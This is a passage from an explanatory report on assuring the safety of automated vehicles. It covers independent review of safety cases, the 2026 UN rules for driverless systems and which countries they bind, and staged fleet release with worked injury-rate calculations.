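The benefit of a review depends on how likely the reviewer is to find serious flaws. In the earlier example, suppose that an independent reviewer who would notice a false key assumption 80 per cent of the time finds none. The doubt then falls from 1 per cent to about 0.2 per cent, and the expected rate falls from 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁷. This is a large improvement for the cost of a review, but the rate is still twice the traffic-jam benchmark. A reviewer who has two weeks and sees only the documents the developer chose will find far fewer flaws.

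A review of one car can also miss problems that arise between organisations. MISRA's *Safety assurance argument context for automated driving* (2024) points out that no single organisation is responsible for ensuring that vehicles, communications and everything else work together safely. The carmaker therefore has to make assumptions about parts of the traffic system it doesn't control, and an assessor hired to examine the car may be unable to check those assumptions.

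### What the 2026 UN rules require

On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations voted for the first global rules for driverless systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 share a technical basis. Both cover systems that perform the whole driving task within an operational design domain, including systems that sometimes hand control back to a driver.

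UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* lists the main requirements. A manufacturer must have an audited safety management system, meaning procedures for handling safety throughout the system's life. It must support its safety claims with simulation, track tests and real-world trials, and show that its test environments, including simulators, are credible. After release, it must monitor the cars, report on their performance and record safety-relevant data. According to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), Japan's representative explained that the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria.

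This approach suits learned functions, because a manufacturer could train a car to pass any fixed list of tests. But an assessor then has to judge an argument, and the rules provide few numbers to judge it by. The draft GTR that regulators approved in January 2026 requires the system to perform "at least to the level of a competent and careful human driver". The safety case must show that the system is free from unreasonable risk and that any residual risk is below that threshold, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

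The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers in the US, supported the GTR but objected that the draft doesn't define how well such a driver performs or how to demonstrate equivalence. Consumer Reports (2026) also called the comparison insufficient without objective criteria. Both are right that the comparison can't serve as an acceptance criterion by itself. Nobody has a reliable crash rate for this group, or for sober, attentive drivers. NCC Group's *Goal-based regulation* warns that in such cases "safe enough" can come to mean whatever is easiest to measure.

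Guidance from the UN working group treats the competent and careful driver as a general concept and lets manufacturers choose how to apply it. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, manufacturers should explain their approach, and no single approach counts as better than the others. So one manufacturer could choose an injury rate of 7.5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour and argue for it, while another could base its case on a model of how a careful driver reacts.

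The drafts treat assumptions in a similar way. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarises proposals for the guidance from spring 2026. One encourages manufacturers to provide calculations that explain how many people they included in their tests and what they assumed. Another, about tests of how the car reaches a safe state after a failure, replaced a reference to statistical methods for choosing the sample size with a request for the reasoning behind the choice and number of scenarios. A third would judge coverage by the operating environment, the car's abilities, the types of scenario and the traffic rules, though it states that none of these is enough on its own.

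Assessors can also run confirmatory tests inside, at the edge of or outside the operational design domain. These can help catch a misleading safety case, but too few can be run to establish a failure rate. If a car passes 50 representative tests, the assessor can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that it would fail less than about 6 per cent of such tests.

One clause in the January draft, "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause collisions", seems to leave no room for residual risk. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation calls this unachievable, since every system has limits, and wants regulators to require the absence of unreasonable risk instead. The standards organisation SAE proposed guidance that is easier to apply. If the car had a collision during the manufacturer's tests or the confirmatory ones, the manufacturer would have to analyse the cause and, if the system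 contributed, show before approval how it dealt with the problem.

Such an analysis may be very difficult for an end-to-end model. Japan raised this concern in a paper submitted to the working group in October 2026 (summarised in GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). The paper lists limited insight into the model's decisions and difficulty in reproducing its behaviour and finding the root cause of accidents. Japan proposes to identify the problems first and then consider whether the rules need special requirements for these models.

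### Which countries the rules bind

The two sets of rules belong to different treaties, as Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains.

| | UN Regulation No. 185 | GTR No. 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 1958 Agreement | 1998 Agreement |
| Examples of members | EU, Japan, South Korea | US, China, Canada |
| Who examines the safety case | An approval authority | An assessor, depending on national law |
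| Legal effect | Binding on countries that apply it, with mutual recognition of approvals | A template that each country decides whether to adopt |
| Position in early December 2026 | Waiting period for objections | Established |

UN Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. A treaty notice dated 30 July gives countries six months to object (United Nations, 2026), although UN News reported after the vote that the rules would probably take effect in about a month. The regulation will count as adopted at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the treaty's members object. If adopted, it still won't apply in countries that object or give notice that they don't intend to apply it yet.

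Under this system, an authority outside the company examines the safety case before the manufacturer can sell the car. Mutual recognition saves manufacturers from repeating the process in each country, but if one authority misses a false assumption, the mistake can spread to every country that accepts its approval. For example, an assumption about how often pedestrians step into the road may be true in the authority's own country but not in others.

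European Union law on fully automated vehicles already covers safety management, traffic scenarios, simulation results and reports from cars in use. China's representative told the working group that her country's regulation builds on the draft GTR and adds more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

The GTR doesn't bind American companies directly. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each member is expected to start a national process for adopting all or part of the GTR, but can decline by giving its reasons in writing. In the US, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA mostly intervenes after it finds a defect. The agency has begun updating its voluntary guidance, which may cover topics such as safety cases and work zones, and is accepting comments until 31 July 2027.

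The United States has the largest body of published driverless data, but no federal requirement for an outside assessor to approve the safety case. State permits fill part of the gap, as California's freeway ban did. Consumer Reports wants NHTSA to require independent assessment if it adopts safety cases, because they could otherwise become "unreviewed self-attestations". The carmakers' alliance replies that outside review doesn't remove subjective judgement. That is true, but outside review can give that judgement to someone who doesn't profit from the release.

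### Release in stages

Burton advises demanding more of a learned function only as the evidence for it improves. Developers can do this by releasing a few cars first and adding more if the results are good. Fraunhofer IKS's *Closing the gaps* similarly proposes criteria for deciding when to deploy a system and how to keep assessing it while uncertainty remains, so that the residual risk stays acceptable.

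A small first stage can remove much of the doubt. In the example at the start of this section, there was a 1 per cent chance that the car severely injured someone every 10,000 hours instead of every 10 million. A hundred cars driving ten hours a day cover 46,000 hours in 46 days. If the car had the higher rate, they would have only a 1 per cent chance of getting through this period without severely injuring anyone. If they do get through it, the chance that the car has the higher rate falls to about 0.01 per cent, and the expected rate falls to 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ severe injuries per hour. The test can be much shorter than the earlier 20 million hours because it only has to rule out a very dangerous car.

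Driving without a severe injury is much less useful for detecting smaller errors in the estimated rate. Suppose there is instead a 10 per cent chance that the true rate is 10⁻⁶ per hour. After 46,000 hours without a severe injury, that chance is still 9.6 per cent. Reducing it to 1 per cent takes about 2.7 million such hours.

Starting small also limits the harm if the car turns out to be very dangerous. At the higher rate, 100 cars severely injure 0.1 people a day, and 10,000 cars severely injure ten. If the company withdraws its cars a week after the first severe injury, the total is about 1.7 severe injuries for the smaller fleet and about 71 for the larger one.

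But if the car is as safe as claimed, 10,000 cars would prevent about 0.23 severe injuries in the 46 days compared with human drivers at the traffic-jam benchmark, and waiting would lose that benefit. With a 1 per cent chance of the higher rate, the small first stage avoids an expected 0.01 × (71 − 1.7) ≈ 0.7 severe injuries, so it is worth the delay. If the company could withdraw the cars within a day, the stage would avoid only about 0.1, which is less than the delay would lose. A fast response can therefore partly replace a slow release, provided the 1 per cent is about right. If the chance is really 10 per cent, the small first stage is better even with withdrawal within a day.

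All of this depends on monitoring that detects the harm. Consumer Reports describes the GTR's system as prompt notification of critical events, followed by short-term reports and periodic reports on trends. It wants US reports to include the distance driven, because a crash count alone doesn't give a rate. It also wants them to state whether the car had left its operational design domain and whether remote staff were involved.

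Monitoring can work faster if it doesn't have to wait for injuries. A European Commission paper summarised by GlobalAutoRegs tested possible warning signs on recordings containing 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Judged by following distance, a randomly chosen crash ranked as more dangerous than a randomly chosen piece of normal driving 88 per cent of the time, compared with 83 per cent when judged by estimated time to a collision. Normal driving is so much more common than crashes that most alarms from either measure would still be false. Neither measure would help much with a pedestrian the car never detected, unless another sensor or a person later found the encounter in the recordings.

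The first stage also tests only the assumptions that matter at that stage. Forty-six days of summer driving provide no evidence about driving in snow, and operating a hundred cars doesn't show whether the remote staff could handle ten thousand.

Monitoring can therefore complete the argument for the next stage, but not for the stage already under way. Before the first cars go out, the developers need evidence that even if their main assumption is false, the cars will harm very few people before the company notices and stops them. This requires a credible upper limit on how dangerous the car could be, a small fleet and a tested way of withdrawing it. With these, the developers can justify the first stage without having proved the final injury rate. If they release the car with only a promise to monitor it, they are testing their claim on people who never agreed to take part.

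The assumption in doubt should determine the fleet size and duration of a stage. If that assumption concerns freeway closures, for example, the stage should end after the fleet has encountered a set number of different closures, not after a set mileage.
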